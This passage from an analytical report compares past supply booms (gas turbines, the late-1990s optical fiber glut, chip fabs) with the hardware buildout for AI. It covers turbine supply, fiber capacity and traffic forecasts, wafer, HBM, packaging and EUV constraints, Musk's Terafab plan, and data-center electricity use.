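| 2002 | 691 |
| 2003 | 650 |
| 2004 | 710 |
| 2007 | 897 |

Gas generation grew about 7% a year during the boom from 1998 to 2002, fell 6% in 2003, and then grew about 8% a year through 2007. These figures include older gas plants and depend on fuel prices and the weather as well as the number of turbines, so they don't measure how fast companies installed new ones. But they make it unlikely that the country had stopped needing gas power. Power companies could generate more from the plants they already had, which brought no new orders to turbine manufacturers with idle factories.

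A modest slowdown in growth can badly hurt turbine manufacturers. Suppose the country's stock of turbines has been growing 10% a year, and growth then drops to 2%. If no turbines are retired, sales fall by almost 80%, even though power companies own more turbines than ever. A manufacturer that had just doubled its factory capacity to keep up with the 10% growth would be using only about a tenth of it.

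### Turbine supply for AI data centers

Gas turbines appeal to AI companies because a developer can install them beside a data center instead of waiting more than five years to connect a large new power source to the grid. The largest makers are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. The 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast piece puts their expected turbine sales over the following five years at about $100 billion. That would buy around 100 gigawatts of generating capacity, or an average of 20 gigawatts a year across all customers.

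AI alone could use most of the turbines that makers expected to sell. The chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 need 11 gigawatts, and a full year of sales at that rate would need about 15. Five years at that pace would require 75 gigawatts, or three-quarters of the makers' expected turbine sales. If AI's yearly additions kept doubling, they would need 30 gigawatts in the second year and 60 in the third, three times the makers' average yearly sales.

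Data centers can also use existing power stations, solar panels and batteries, so a turbine shortage wouldn't stop the buildout by itself. But gas could supply only a shrinking share of each year's additions unless turbine makers expanded a great deal. At the time of the Dwarkesh Podcast piece, they were investing a combined total of about $5 billion a year across all their divisions.

Their caution is reasonable, because a factory that makes power equipment has to earn back its cost over decades. The Dwarkesh Podcast piece estimates that, at the usual profit margins, a new one is worth building only if demand from AI lasts 10 to 30 years. The makers have also expanded once before for a surge in electricity demand that didn't last.

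Power-equipment makers are also more exposed to a slowdown than chipmakers. AI chips lose their value in about three years, according to the same piece, whereas power equipment lasts for decades. When a data center replaces its chips with new ones that draw the same power, it can keep its turbines.

For example, suppose that the stocks of AI chips and turbines have both been doubling every year and then stop growing, and that a third of the chips and a thirtieth of the turbines retire each year. Chip sales fall by half, because customers still replace a third of their chips each year, while turbine sales fall by about 94%. A turbine maker that expanded fast enough to keep up with AI would risk a loss if growth stopped, unless its customers paid enough in advance to cover it.

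## Optical fiber, 1996 to 2005

While turbine makers were enlarging their factories, American telecom companies were also building for demand that didn't arrive. They mainly laid optical fiber, thin strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the country's local and long-distance telephone markets to competition, and investors expected internet traffic to grow extremely fast. More than a dozen companies built expensive new networks, and most of the long-distance data carriers later filed for bankruptcy, as Dreazen reported in *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (2002).

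### How much fiber they laid

Route miles measure the length of the path, and fiber miles measure the total length of the strands. Two cables along the same 100-mile path, each with 10 strands, make 100 route miles and 2,000 fiber miles. That example comes from Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update*, a survey by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecom companies. The survey gives these totals for long-distance carriers:

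| Year | Fiber miles in place at year-end | Added during the year | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | 918,000 | 463,000 | 2.0× |
| 1988 | 1,723,000 | 430,000 | 1.3× |
| 1992 | 2,236,000 | 24,000 | 1.01× |
| 1995 | 2,587,000 | 129,000 | 1.05× |
| 1996 | 2,950,000 | 363,000 | 1.14× |

Fiber construction first boomed in the 1980s, when the technology was new and carriers had little of it installed. Building almost stopped in 1992 and picked up again in 1996. Some of the 1996 increase may be older fiber, because 113,000 of the added miles belonged to Qwest, for which the survey has no earlier figures.

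Odlyzko estimates in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (2002) that long-distance fiber miles in the United States grew fivefold during the boom, between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, an average of 1.5× a year. The Telecommunications Industry Association, a trade group, found fivefold growth from 1997 to 2000, an average of 1.7× a year, according to Lightwave's *TIA calls for more U.S. optical capacity* (2002).

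A third estimate also implies the lower growth rate, 1.5× a year. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003), the research firm KMI counted 170 million kilometers of fiber in the United States at the end of 2001, 23% of it in long-distance systems. The long-distance share was about 24 million miles, eight times the FCC's total for 1996. On these figures, companies added an average of more than 4 million long-distance fiber miles a year, about twelve times as many as in 1996. KMI may have counted some networks that the FCC didn't, so the true increase could be smaller.

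Fiber as a whole grew much more slowly. The trade group found that all American fiber, including local networks, grew 1.5× over the three years it studied, or about 1.14× a year. Worldwide, companies laid 100 million miles of fiber in the two years to mid-2001, according to the Deseret News. That was about a third of KMI's count of the world's fiber at the end of 2001.

Even the long-distance figures overstate how much carriers dug. The FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* (2000) reports that long-distance route miles nearly doubled between 1995 and early 2000, a growth rate of less than 1.2× a year. Most of the cost of a new route is digging and buying rights of way, so carriers laid cables with as many as 432 strands and left empty ducts beside them for later. They also swapped and leased fiber among themselves. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks,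 1990-2001*, found that the entry of new networks looks much more moderate when these shared miles are excluded.

The FCC forecast that undersea cable capacity in 2001 would be about 140 times its 1996 level, or growth of 2.7× a year. Capacity here means how much data the cables could carry, so the forecast includes better equipment as well as new cable.

Telecom companies' capital spending grew more slowly than long-distance fiber. The World Bank (2026) reports that it rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. The figures come from Doms's *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (2004), which adds up the accounts of publicly traded telecom service providers. They cover everything those companies built, not only fiber, and include some projects abroad. Spending grew about 1.2× a year during the boom, then fell 60% in two years, to $49 billion in 2002.

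### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The most influential forecast came from UUNet, WorldCom's internet subsidiary. In a 1997 paper, the software company Inktomi quoted an estimate by UUNet's chief scientist that network traffic was doubling every 100 days. The Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998 and the FCC in 2000. People familiar with UUNet told Dreazen that the company routinely counted capacity as traffic. WorldCom denied misleading anyone on purpose and said the number referred to its network's capacity, which was growing very quickly to meet orders from internet providers.

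Traffic really had grown at almost that rate for a while. It rose from 16 terabytes a month on the main American backbone in December 1994 to about 1,500 on all of them in December 1996, or nearly 10× a year. But Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, found that growth had already slowed to about 2× a year. The two AT&T researchers updated their estimates in *Growth of the Internet* (2001). The last column shows where doubling every 100 days would have led from the same starting point:

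| December | Estimated traffic on US internet backbones, terabytes a month | With doubling every 100 days from 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 5–8 million |

Traffic that doubles every year grows by a factor of 8 in three years, while traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 2,000, because three years contain almost eleven 100-day periods. At the faster rate, traffic at the end of 2000 would have been more than 200 times what it actually was.

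Coffman and Odlyzko's measurements were rough, since most internet providers kept their data secret. They used "doubling" to mean growth of 70% to 150% a year, which multiplies traffic by 5 to 16 over three years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* cites an estimate by the consulting firm RHK of about 200% a year, or 27-fold over three years. All of these estimates are far below 2,000-fold.

Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the 150 million American internet users would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second continuously. Most had modems that could receive at most 0.028 megabits per second.

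Some investors were also confident because they expected new capacity to create its own demand. The Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman compared bandwidth to an attic and said that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used." Coffman and Odlyzko reported that when JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States in 1998, traffic rose by less than a third over the next few days. When the Swiss academic network tripled the capacity of its transatlantic link later that year, there was only a small, brief spurt in traffic.

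A lack of capacity may have briefly held traffic back, though. In *off-topic*, a summary of network engineers' recollections posted to a mailing list, some engineers blamed the 1997 slowdown largely on equipment makers, which didn't yet have the technology to carry more traffic. If they were right, measured growth that year understates demand. But traffic kept growing at about the same rate in the following years, when capacity was plentiful.

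Slow construction made the forecasting error more expensive. A new long-distance link could take two years if the carrier had to get permission to cross land and dig. A carrier that expected traffic to double every year would therefore plan for four times its current traffic, while one that expected it to double every 100 days would plan for about 160 times its current traffic.

### How one strand came to carry a hundred times more

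In a basic fiber link, a laser at one end of the strand sends pulses of light, and a detector at the other end turns them back into electrical signals. A second stream of data needs a second strand. Wavelength-division multiplexing lets many streams share a strand by giving each one its own wavelength, or color, of light.

Each stream has its own laser, tuned to a slightly different wavelength. A device called a multiplexer combines the beams and sends them into the strand. Amplifiers along the route strengthen all the wavelengths at once. At the far end, another device separates them and directs each one to its own detector.

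Once the multiplexers and amplifiers are in place, a carrier can add capacity without digging, by plugging in another laser and detector at the ends of the cable. It can add one wavelength at a time, as customers appear. Carriers could often add the new equipment to cables they had laid years earlier.

Older systems still in use in 1996 carried about 1.2 gigabits per second on a pair of strands. By 2002, carriers could buy equipment that put 80 wavelengths on a single strand, each carrying 10 gigabits per second, for a total of 800 gigabits per second. Odlyzko estimated that total traffic on American internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002. A single strand with the new equipment could have carried more than twice that, although a network needs many strands because its customers are in different places.

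The new equipment did give carriers some reason to lay more cable. *Growth in the “New Economy”* explains that the equipment worked best on new types of fiber with better optical properties, so part of the gain in capacity per strand depended on laying new cable. Better equipment also made some cables obsolete long before they wore out. In 2002, operators shut down TAT-8, the first transatlantic fiber cable, because its total capacity was about one-eighteenth of what a single wavelength could carry on the latest cables.

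### Why growing traffic didn't prevent a glut

Odlyzko's estimates for American long-distance networks show how far supply outran demand:

| | Growth from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001 | Growth factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fiber miles | 5× | 1.5× |
| Capacity of each strand | 100× | 3.2× |
| Potential capacity | 500× | 4.7× |
| Demand | 4× | 1.4× |

If the capacity of each strand had stayed the same, the extra fiber would have roughly matched demand, since miles of fiber grew fivefold and demand grew fourfold. Carriers could also have met the demand without laying any new long-distance fiber, at least on routes that already had cable, because better equipment alone could raise capacity 100-fold. Doing both raised potential capacity 500-fold, which was 125 times the increase in demand.

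Demand grew only fourfold over four years, even though internet traffic doubled every year, because the internet started with a small share of long-distance bandwidth. At the end of 1997, it used about 10% of that bandwidth and was growing 100% a year. Private data lines used 45% and were growing 40% a year, and voice calls used the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. After four years at those rates, the internet would need 1.6 times the original total bandwidth, private lines 1.7 times and voice 0.7 times, for a total of 4 times.

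Some planners applied the internet's growth rate to the whole network, which would have led them to expect 16-fold growth even with the correct rate. If the internet had doubled every 100 days, it alone would have needed about 2,500 times the bandwidth of the entire 1997 network by the end of 2001. A 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too little, so the builders' plans made sense if they believed the forecast.

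The 500-fold figure is for potential capacity, which assumes that carriers install the best equipment on every strand. They never came close to doing that, because the equipment was expensive and they could put off buying it until they had customers.

Fiber's potential capacity grew 4.7× a year, close to the recent growth of 4.6× a year in capacity for running AI agents. But the AI figure is for chips that companies had already bought, while most of fiber's potential capacity required equipment that nobody had ordered.

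### What the 2.7% figure measured

Dreazen reported in 2002 that only 2.7% of the country's installed fiber was "actually being used," citing the research firm TeleGeography. The article didn't define "used," and people at the time measured fiber use in several very different ways.

One measure is the share of strands that are lit, meaning they have working equipment attached. The trade group cited estimates that 25% of American backbone fiber was lit. Wired reported a lower figure from TeleGeography, about 11% for cables linking major cities in the United States and Europe.

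Another measure compares lit capacity with what the fibers could carry if carriers lit every wavelength on every fiber. TeleGeography estimated that about 10% of fibers carried traffic and that carriers had lit only 10% of the wavelengths on those, or about 1% of all possible wavelengths. By the same kind of comparison, carriers had lit 1.3% of potential capacity into Chicago and 1.8% in Europe.

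The 2.7% was probably a figure of this second kind, since TeleGeography's own estimate for lit strands was about four times as high. If so, most of the unused capacity was in spare strands, which had been cheap to add, or would have required equipment that carriers hadn't bought. The figure therefore didn't mean that 97% of the strands were idle, let alone that 97% of the money was wasted.

People often confuse that number with a 3% estimate that the bank Merrill Lynch published in March 2001. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) asked the bank's analysts how they got it. They had divided average traffic by available capacity, without allowing for busy periods or for the roughly 40% of capacity that carriers keep as a backup in case a cable fails. If a carrier reserves 40% and its peak traffic is ten times the average, a network with no excess capacity will average only 6% use.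 The analysts still thought 3% was low, because the average from 1985 to 1990 had been about 15%.

Local networks had much less unused fiber. According to the trade group, carriers had lit between 45% and 75% of the fiber within metropolitan areas by the end of 2001, and many homes and businesses still had no fast connection. Companies had built the most on routes where a single cable could serve whole cities, and much less on the last stretch to each customer. Slow local connections also slowed the growth of long-distance traffic, because they limited how much data customers could send and receive.

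### Falling prices and bankruptcies

A high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, according to TeleGeography data published by the Richmond Fed. Prices between major American and European cities fell about 70% a year for three years (Mark, *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?*, 2002), a total drop of about 97%.

When prices fall by two-thirds in a year, a carrier has to sell three times as much capacity to keep its revenue constant. Internet traffic was only doubling each year, so a carrier whose sales grew in line with traffic would lose about a third of its revenue each year. It would still owe the same interest on the loans it took out to build its network.

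The extra capacity outlasted the bankruptcies because the cables stayed in the ground and other companies could buy them cheaply. Companies that came out of bankruptcy without their old debts could charge even less, which put pressure on competitors that had avoided it. The glut could last for years because fiber stays useful for decades, whereas AI chips lose most of their value in a few years.

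Communications of the ACM reports more than 60 telecom bankruptcies, while the World Bank counts 23. WorldCom's bankruptcy was the largest in American history up to that time, and the company also had more than $7.4 billion in accounting irregularities. The industry had built up over $1 trillion in debt worldwide, and its stocks lost $4 trillion in value, according to Noam (2006).

Equipment makers suffered too, as the gas-turbine makers did. Carriers with dark fiber could keep growing for years without buying more. JDS Uniphase, which made network components, lost $56 billion in a year. Corning, the largest fiber maker, shut down plants and laid off 12,000 workers, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002).

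### How long demand took to catch up

In 2001 Merrill Lynch expected carriers to need more capacity within about two years. But international internet capacity grew just under 40% in 2002, after more than doubling every year since the invention of the web browser, according to Light Reading's *Global Internet backbone growth slowed dramatically in 2002* (2002). Noam dates the industry's stabilization to 2004, though carriers could still have had plenty of unused fiber then.

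Demand for international network capacity rose more than 22-fold in the seven years to 2009, or about 1.56× a year, according to TeleGeography data in Cablefax. Operators kept up largely by adding wavelengths to fiber they already had. Nearly 90% of the American operators in TeleGeography's survey planned to light more wavelengths in 2010.

Between 1997 and 2001, potential capacity outgrew demand by a factor of 125. Demand growing at 1.56× a year would take about 11 years to make up that difference. This is only a rough guide to the American long-distance market, because the growth rate is for international networks and equipment kept improving. But new construction suggests a similar delay. Companies laid an estimated 19 million miles of fiber in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. Even then, the rush to build new nationwide networks hadn't returned, and much of the older fiber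 was still dark.

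## Semiconductor factories

Chip factories went through a boom and bust in the same years as optical fiber, and AI depends on them directly. An AI chip needs space on a silicon wafer, several stacks of memory and time on a packaging line. Manufacturers have expanded the supply of these three at very different speeds.

### From wafer to finished AI chip

A wafer is a disc of silicon, usually 300 millimeters across. A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits on it in layers. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to project a pattern onto the wafer, and other machines then add or remove material according to the pattern. After dozens of layers, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into dies.

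The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each machine costs about $180 million and contains roughly 100,000 parts, according to *Terafab*, an essay by the former ASML engineer fernandovd. A laser produces the ultraviolet light by striking droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and mirrors from the German company Zeiss direct it. A wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips passes through an EUV machine about 15 times.

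Logic dies do the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, produces about 90% of the most advanced logic wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They make dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, then stack and connect them vertically.

Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, places them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds thousands of short connections. Nvidia's B200 has two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and one logic wafer yields enough good dies for about 25 B200s.

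| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Develop a new manufacturing process, build capacity and reach high volume | 5–7 years |
| Build a fab | 2–3 years |
| Raise a new fab to high output | 1–2 more years |
| Build, install and qualify an EUV machine | Months, plus the wait for a place in the queue |
| From making the logic dies to shipping the AI chip | About 16 weeks |
| From packaging to shipping | About 8 weeks |

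TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, gave the factory times in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The last two rows are Epoch AI's estimates. Memory stacks must arrive before packaging starts, so their makers also have to finish them at least eight weeks ahead.

A chipmaker with spare capacity can respond to a new order within months, but one that needs a new fab takes three to five years. TSMC can sometimes start production sooner. 张 (2026) writes in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language report on TSMC's October earnings call, that the company had just decided to add another fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and planned to start volume production there in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the call, but output will only be starting to ramp up then, and the new fab will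 join a cluster that TSMC already runs.

### How fast wafer capacity has grown

The trade association SEMI reports the area of silicon wafers that suppliers ship each year, which is a measure of physical growth.

| Year | Silicon shipped, billion square inches |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | 5.6 |
| 2001 | 3.9 |
| 2008 | 8.1 |
| 2009 | 6.7 |
| 2010 | 9.4 |
| 2022 | 14.7 |
| 2024 | 12.3 |

Shipments grew only about 1.045× a year between 2000 and 2022. They jumped 1.4× in 2010, mostly because fabs that had cut production during the financial crisis went back to full use. Chipmakers increased their effective output much faster by fitting more circuits onto each square inch, similar to how telecom companies sent more wavelengths through each strand of fiber.

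Silicon shipments fell 17% between 2022 and 2024, while AI chip sales rose sharply. AI chips were too small a part of the industry to make up for weak sales elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that the world had 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for 2025's chips, and that the four largest AI chip designers used about 12% of them. That is about 400,000 wafers, or less than 0.4% of the silicon area shipped in 2024.

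Capacity for the most advanced chips is growing faster than total chip capacity. Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones. In 2025 SEMI forecast that capacity at 7 nanometers and below would grow about 1.14× a year from 2024 to 2028, compared with 1.07× for all chips. Chipmakers have raised their spending plans since then, so the forecast may be too low.

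Capacity for a single new process can grow much faster for a while. TSMC began high-volume production at 2 nanometers in late 2025 and expects its yearly capacity to more than double in 2027. But 2-nanometer chips brought in only 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so this growth starts from a small base. TSMC is also converting some 5-nanometer equipment to make 3-nanometer chips, so some of the growth in 3-nanometer capacity comes from reducing 5-nanometer capacity.

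The best-known national expansions were in memory. Japanese companies raised their share of world DRAM sales from under 30% in 1978 to roughly 75% in 1986, so their sales outgrew the market by about 12% a year. South Korea's Samsung entered the business in 1983 and was the largest DRAM maker about a decade later. These figures measure sales, so they don't give a growth rate for factories. The gains also include business taken from competitors such as Intel, which had started as a memory company but stopped making DRAM in 1985 after prices collapsed.

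### Why manufacturers are cautious

Memory prices have collapsed repeatedly, largely because fabs take so long to build. During a shortage, prices rise and several companies decide to expand. Their fabs open two or three years later, often at about the same time, and supply overshoots demand.

The glut then lasts because most of a fab's costs are fixed. Suppose a company buys $20 billion of equipment and spreads the cost over five years. It has a $4 billion annual expense whether or not the fab makes anything, so it keeps producing as long as the price of its chips covers materials, power and labor. The swings are worst in memory because customers can easily replace one company's standard DRAM with another's.

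Makers of advanced logic chips have more loyal customers, but they also have to guess demand years ahead. TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, when customers were already rushing to buy AI chips. Because factories take years to build, much of the capacity available in 2026 depended on decisions made in those years.

TSMC also discounts its customers' forecasts. In July 2026 Wei said that every customer tells the truth, but added, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If four chip designers each expect to win 40% of a market and order accordingly, together they order 160% of what the market needs. TSMC checks construction and power at its customers' data centers to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

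Even so, TSMC is expanding quickly. It plans 13 advanced chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years, and its planned investment in Arizona has reached $265 billion. But it won't commit to a schedule for the latest $100 billion of that, which lets it slow down if demand weakens. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth but left its capital budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

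### The ramp since 2023

| Year | TSMC's packaging capacity at year-end, wafers a month | TSMC's capital spending, $ billion | ASML's EUV machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 30 | 53 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 30 | 44 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 40–41 | 48 |
| 2026 | 130,000 (expected) | 60–64 (planned) | 65 (capacity) |
| 2027 | – | 75–90 (analysts' forecasts) | 85 (planned capacity) |
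| 2028 | – | – | 105–110 (under study in July 2026) |

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so that column uses outside estimates from Epoch AI's compilation through 2025 and from fernandovd for 2026. The spending figure for 2025 comes from SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. The EUV figures through 2025 are machines sold, and the later ones come from the growth plans ASML (2026) announced in July.

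Packaging capacity grew about 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025, and it should grow about 1.9× again in 2026. This is one of the fastest physical expansions in the industry, and it roughly matches the growth of AI hardware measured in watts. Packaging can expand this quickly partly because it is relatively cheap. TSMC assigns 70% to 80% of its 2026 capital budget to advanced manufacturing processes and only 10% to 20%, or at most about $13 billion, to packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

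HBM sales have grown at a similar rate. Epoch AI cites Micron's estimates that the world market grew 1.9×, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Price changes affect that figure, and physical growth may be slower. Samsung, for example, aims to increase its HBM capacity by 47% in 2026, according to fernandovd.

The supply of EUV machines is growing more slowly. Chipmakers were using about 330 in high-volume production at the end of 2025. Adding 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and about 107 in 2028 would expand the fleet by 1.2× a year, if none retire. Newer and upgraded machines also print more wafers per hour. ASML hopes to raise the speed from 220 wafers an hour to about 330 by 2030, or 1.1× a year. But newer chip designs need more EUV passes per wafer, which offsets some of that gain. So 1.2× a year is a reasonable rough estimate for growth in the supply of advanced wafers.

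ASML's suppliers make it hard for the company to expand much faster. Zeiss, for instance, depends on a small number of specialists who train for years to polish mirrors. ASML's own buildings don't seem to be the limit yet. Its managers said on the July earnings call that they could carry out the planned expansion without a new clean room, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese summary and transcript.

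By October ASML no longer expected its planned supply to meet demand in either 2027 or 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company was looking for ways to expand beyond the extra 30% it had considered for 2028, and that some customers were asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. Orders that far ahead give ASML and its suppliers more reason to expand, though customers may scale back their plans if the AI market weakens.

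### Packaging and memory limited AI chips in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's supply of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory to make AI chips in 2025, but only about 12% of the supply of advanced logic dies. It multiplied the number of chips by the silicon, memory and packaging that each one needs, adjusted for inventory at Nvidia and AMD, and compared the totals with estimated world supply.

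Logic fabs were busy too, but AI chip designers could outbid the fabs' other customers, who made phones, computers and networking chips, for wafers. Almost all of the supply of packaging and HBM already went to AI chips, so making more of them required more packaging lines and more HBM.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC's expansion then eased that limit, and the four companies' share of packaging fell to roughly 80% to 85%. Memory became the tighter limit during 2025, partly because each chip needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as the H200.

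American designers also gained some HBM that would otherwise have gone to China. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US export controls largely closed that market. The extra supply helped the American companies expand in 2025, but it was a one-time gain.

The four companies' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share of the total went from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI.

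The limits have kept shifting since then. In January 2026 TSMC's managers called its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, as Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* reports. By July Wei was saying packaging was tight enough to limit customers' growth, even though TSMC was on course to nearly double its capacity that year. HBM makers had sold nearly all they could produce, and Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027.

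### Taking capacity from phones and computers

AI chip production can grow faster than the factories behind it if AI takes a larger share of their output. The growth factor for wafers used in AI is

growth in AI wafers = growth in total wafers × growth in AI's share

If total wafer production grows 1.2× a year and AI's share of it grows 1.67× a year, the number of wafers used for AI doubles each year. But AI's share can't exceed 100%, and once it stops rising, the number of wafers used for AI can grow only as fast as total production, at 1.2× a year.

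The next table applies this to advanced logic. It starts with AI's 12% share in 2025, sets total supply that year at 100, and assumes that each year supply grows 1.2× and AI demand doubles.

| Year | Total supply | Wafers for AI | AI's share | Left for other uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 100 | 12 | 12% | 88 |
| 2026 | 120 | 24 | 20% | 96 |
| 2027 | 144 | 48 | 33% | 96 |
| 2028 | 173 | 96 | 56% | 77 |
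| 2029 | 207 | 192 | 93% | 15 |
| 2030 | 249 | 249 at most | 100% | 0 |

Other customers don't lose any wafers until 2028 in this example, because growth in total supply covers AI's needs. In 2029 they lose four-fifths of what they had the year before. Phone and computer makers would probably bid aggressively for their remaining wafers well before then, so AI's growth would likely slow before its share reached 93%. Even if AI took every wafer, growth in its supply would fall from 2× in 2029 to 1.3× in 2030 and 1.2× afterwards.

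TSMC's 2026 accounts are consistent with the early rows. Its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose about 45% between the first and third quarters, while smartphone revenue rose about 5%. AI was therefore gaining share without yet shrinking TSMC's phone business, although revenue also reflects prices.

AI is already displacing other uses of memory. Memory makers can use much of the same factory capacity for HBM or ordinary DRAM, but Micron has said HBM takes about three times as much wafer area to store the same amount of data. So when a manufacturer moves wafers to HBM, phones and computers lose about three gigabytes of memory for every gigabyte AI gains.

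The market research firm IDC found that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders were taking about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of both phones and computers to fall about 14%. It expects shipments of both to fall again in 2027. It forecasts the steepest drop for phones priced under $200, from 533 million sold in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

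If AI already uses half of the world's memory capacity, taking the other half would only double its supply and would leave nothing for phones, computers or ordinary servers. With AI demand doubling every year and total capacity growing 1.2×, AI would need all of the world's memory capacity in less than a year and a half. Memory therefore has much less room for further reallocation than logic.

High prices give memory makers a strong reason to build. Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. ASML's managers attributed 75% growth in its memory business to expansion in both HBM and ordinary DRAM, and to new designs that need more lithography. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines, which would shift some of the risk of another glut from the manufacturer to the buyers.

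### Terafab and the supply of EUV machines

In March 2026 Elon Musk announced Terafab, a plan to make enough chips each year to use one terawatt of power, about twice the average electrical output of the United States. Musk said the world's chip industry was producing about 2% of what his companies would need. The companies planned to work with Intel, which has its own advanced manufacturing process.

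Fernandovd tested the plan by assuming that Terafab made Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A server rack with 72 of them draws about 120 kilowatts, so a terawatt would require 600 million chips a year. At 25 chips per wafer, that is 24 million logic wafers, or about 28 million including those for the accompanying processors and networking chips.

At 15 EUV passes per wafer, Terafab would need 420 million passes a year. An EUV machine that processes 220 wafers an hour and runs 85% of the time can make 1.64 million passes a year, so Terafab would need about 256 machines. That is nearly every EUV machine ASML plans to make from 2026 through 2028.

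Existing factories suggest that Terafab would need far more machines. On the same assumptions, about 30 machines could print the world's yearly output of advanced logic wafers, but chipmakers have about 330. Some of those print memory, others are older and slower, and wafers often need longer exposures than the advertised speed assumes. Even if only half of the machines make advanced logic, the industry uses about 50 for every million advanced logic wafers it produces a year. At that rate, Terafab would need about 1,400 machines. ASML would take almost 13 years to build them at 110 a year, even if it sold none to other customers.

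By the same ratio, the 85 EUV machines planned for 2027 could print about 1.7 million more wafers a year, enough for Blackwell chips that need about 70 gigawatts. That is only 7% of Musk's target, but nearly five times the roughly 15 gigawatts needed by AI chips sold in 2025. This rough estimate assumes that every new machine makes AI logic chips, but memory makers need some of the machines too. So EUV supply would allow AI chip production to double a couple more times, but rules out a terawatt a year anytime soon.

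Memory and packaging would have to grow even more. Terafab would need 4.8 billion memory stacks a year, at least 12 times fernandovd's estimate of 300 to 400 million for world output in 2026. That estimate looks high, so the gap may be even wider. Companies sold only about 10 million AI chips in 2025, with around eight stacks each at most. Terafab would also need about 40 times TSMC's 2026 packaging capacity. Growth of 1.9× a year would close that gap in about six years, but no packaging ramp has kept up that pace for so long.

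When asked about Terafab in April, Wei repeated that there are "no shortcuts" to building and ramping up a fab. By October, TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC operate the factory. TSMC's experience might help Terafab start production sooner, but the factory would still need EUV machines from the same limited supply.

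## Cloud data centers

AI chips have to be installed in a building with enough power and cooling. Technology companies had plenty of experience with such buildings before the AI boom. In 2006 Amazon started renting out storage and computing over the internet, so a customer could use a server for an hour instead of buying one. Other companies followed, and the business, which became known as cloud computing, grew until it needed data centers the size of warehouses.

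Cloud companies rarely publish how many servers they own, so the best long record of physical growth is estimated electricity use. The US estimates come from a series of reports by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government-funded research lab.

### Three periods of growth

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated how much electricity American data centers used from 2000 to 2014. *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimates for the later years and extended them to 2023. The last three rows below come from *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). Its shipment data end in late 2025, so the 2025 figure is partly a forecast and the 2026 figure is entirely a forecast.

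| Period | Growth over the period | Growth factor per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000–2005 | 1.9× | 1.14× |
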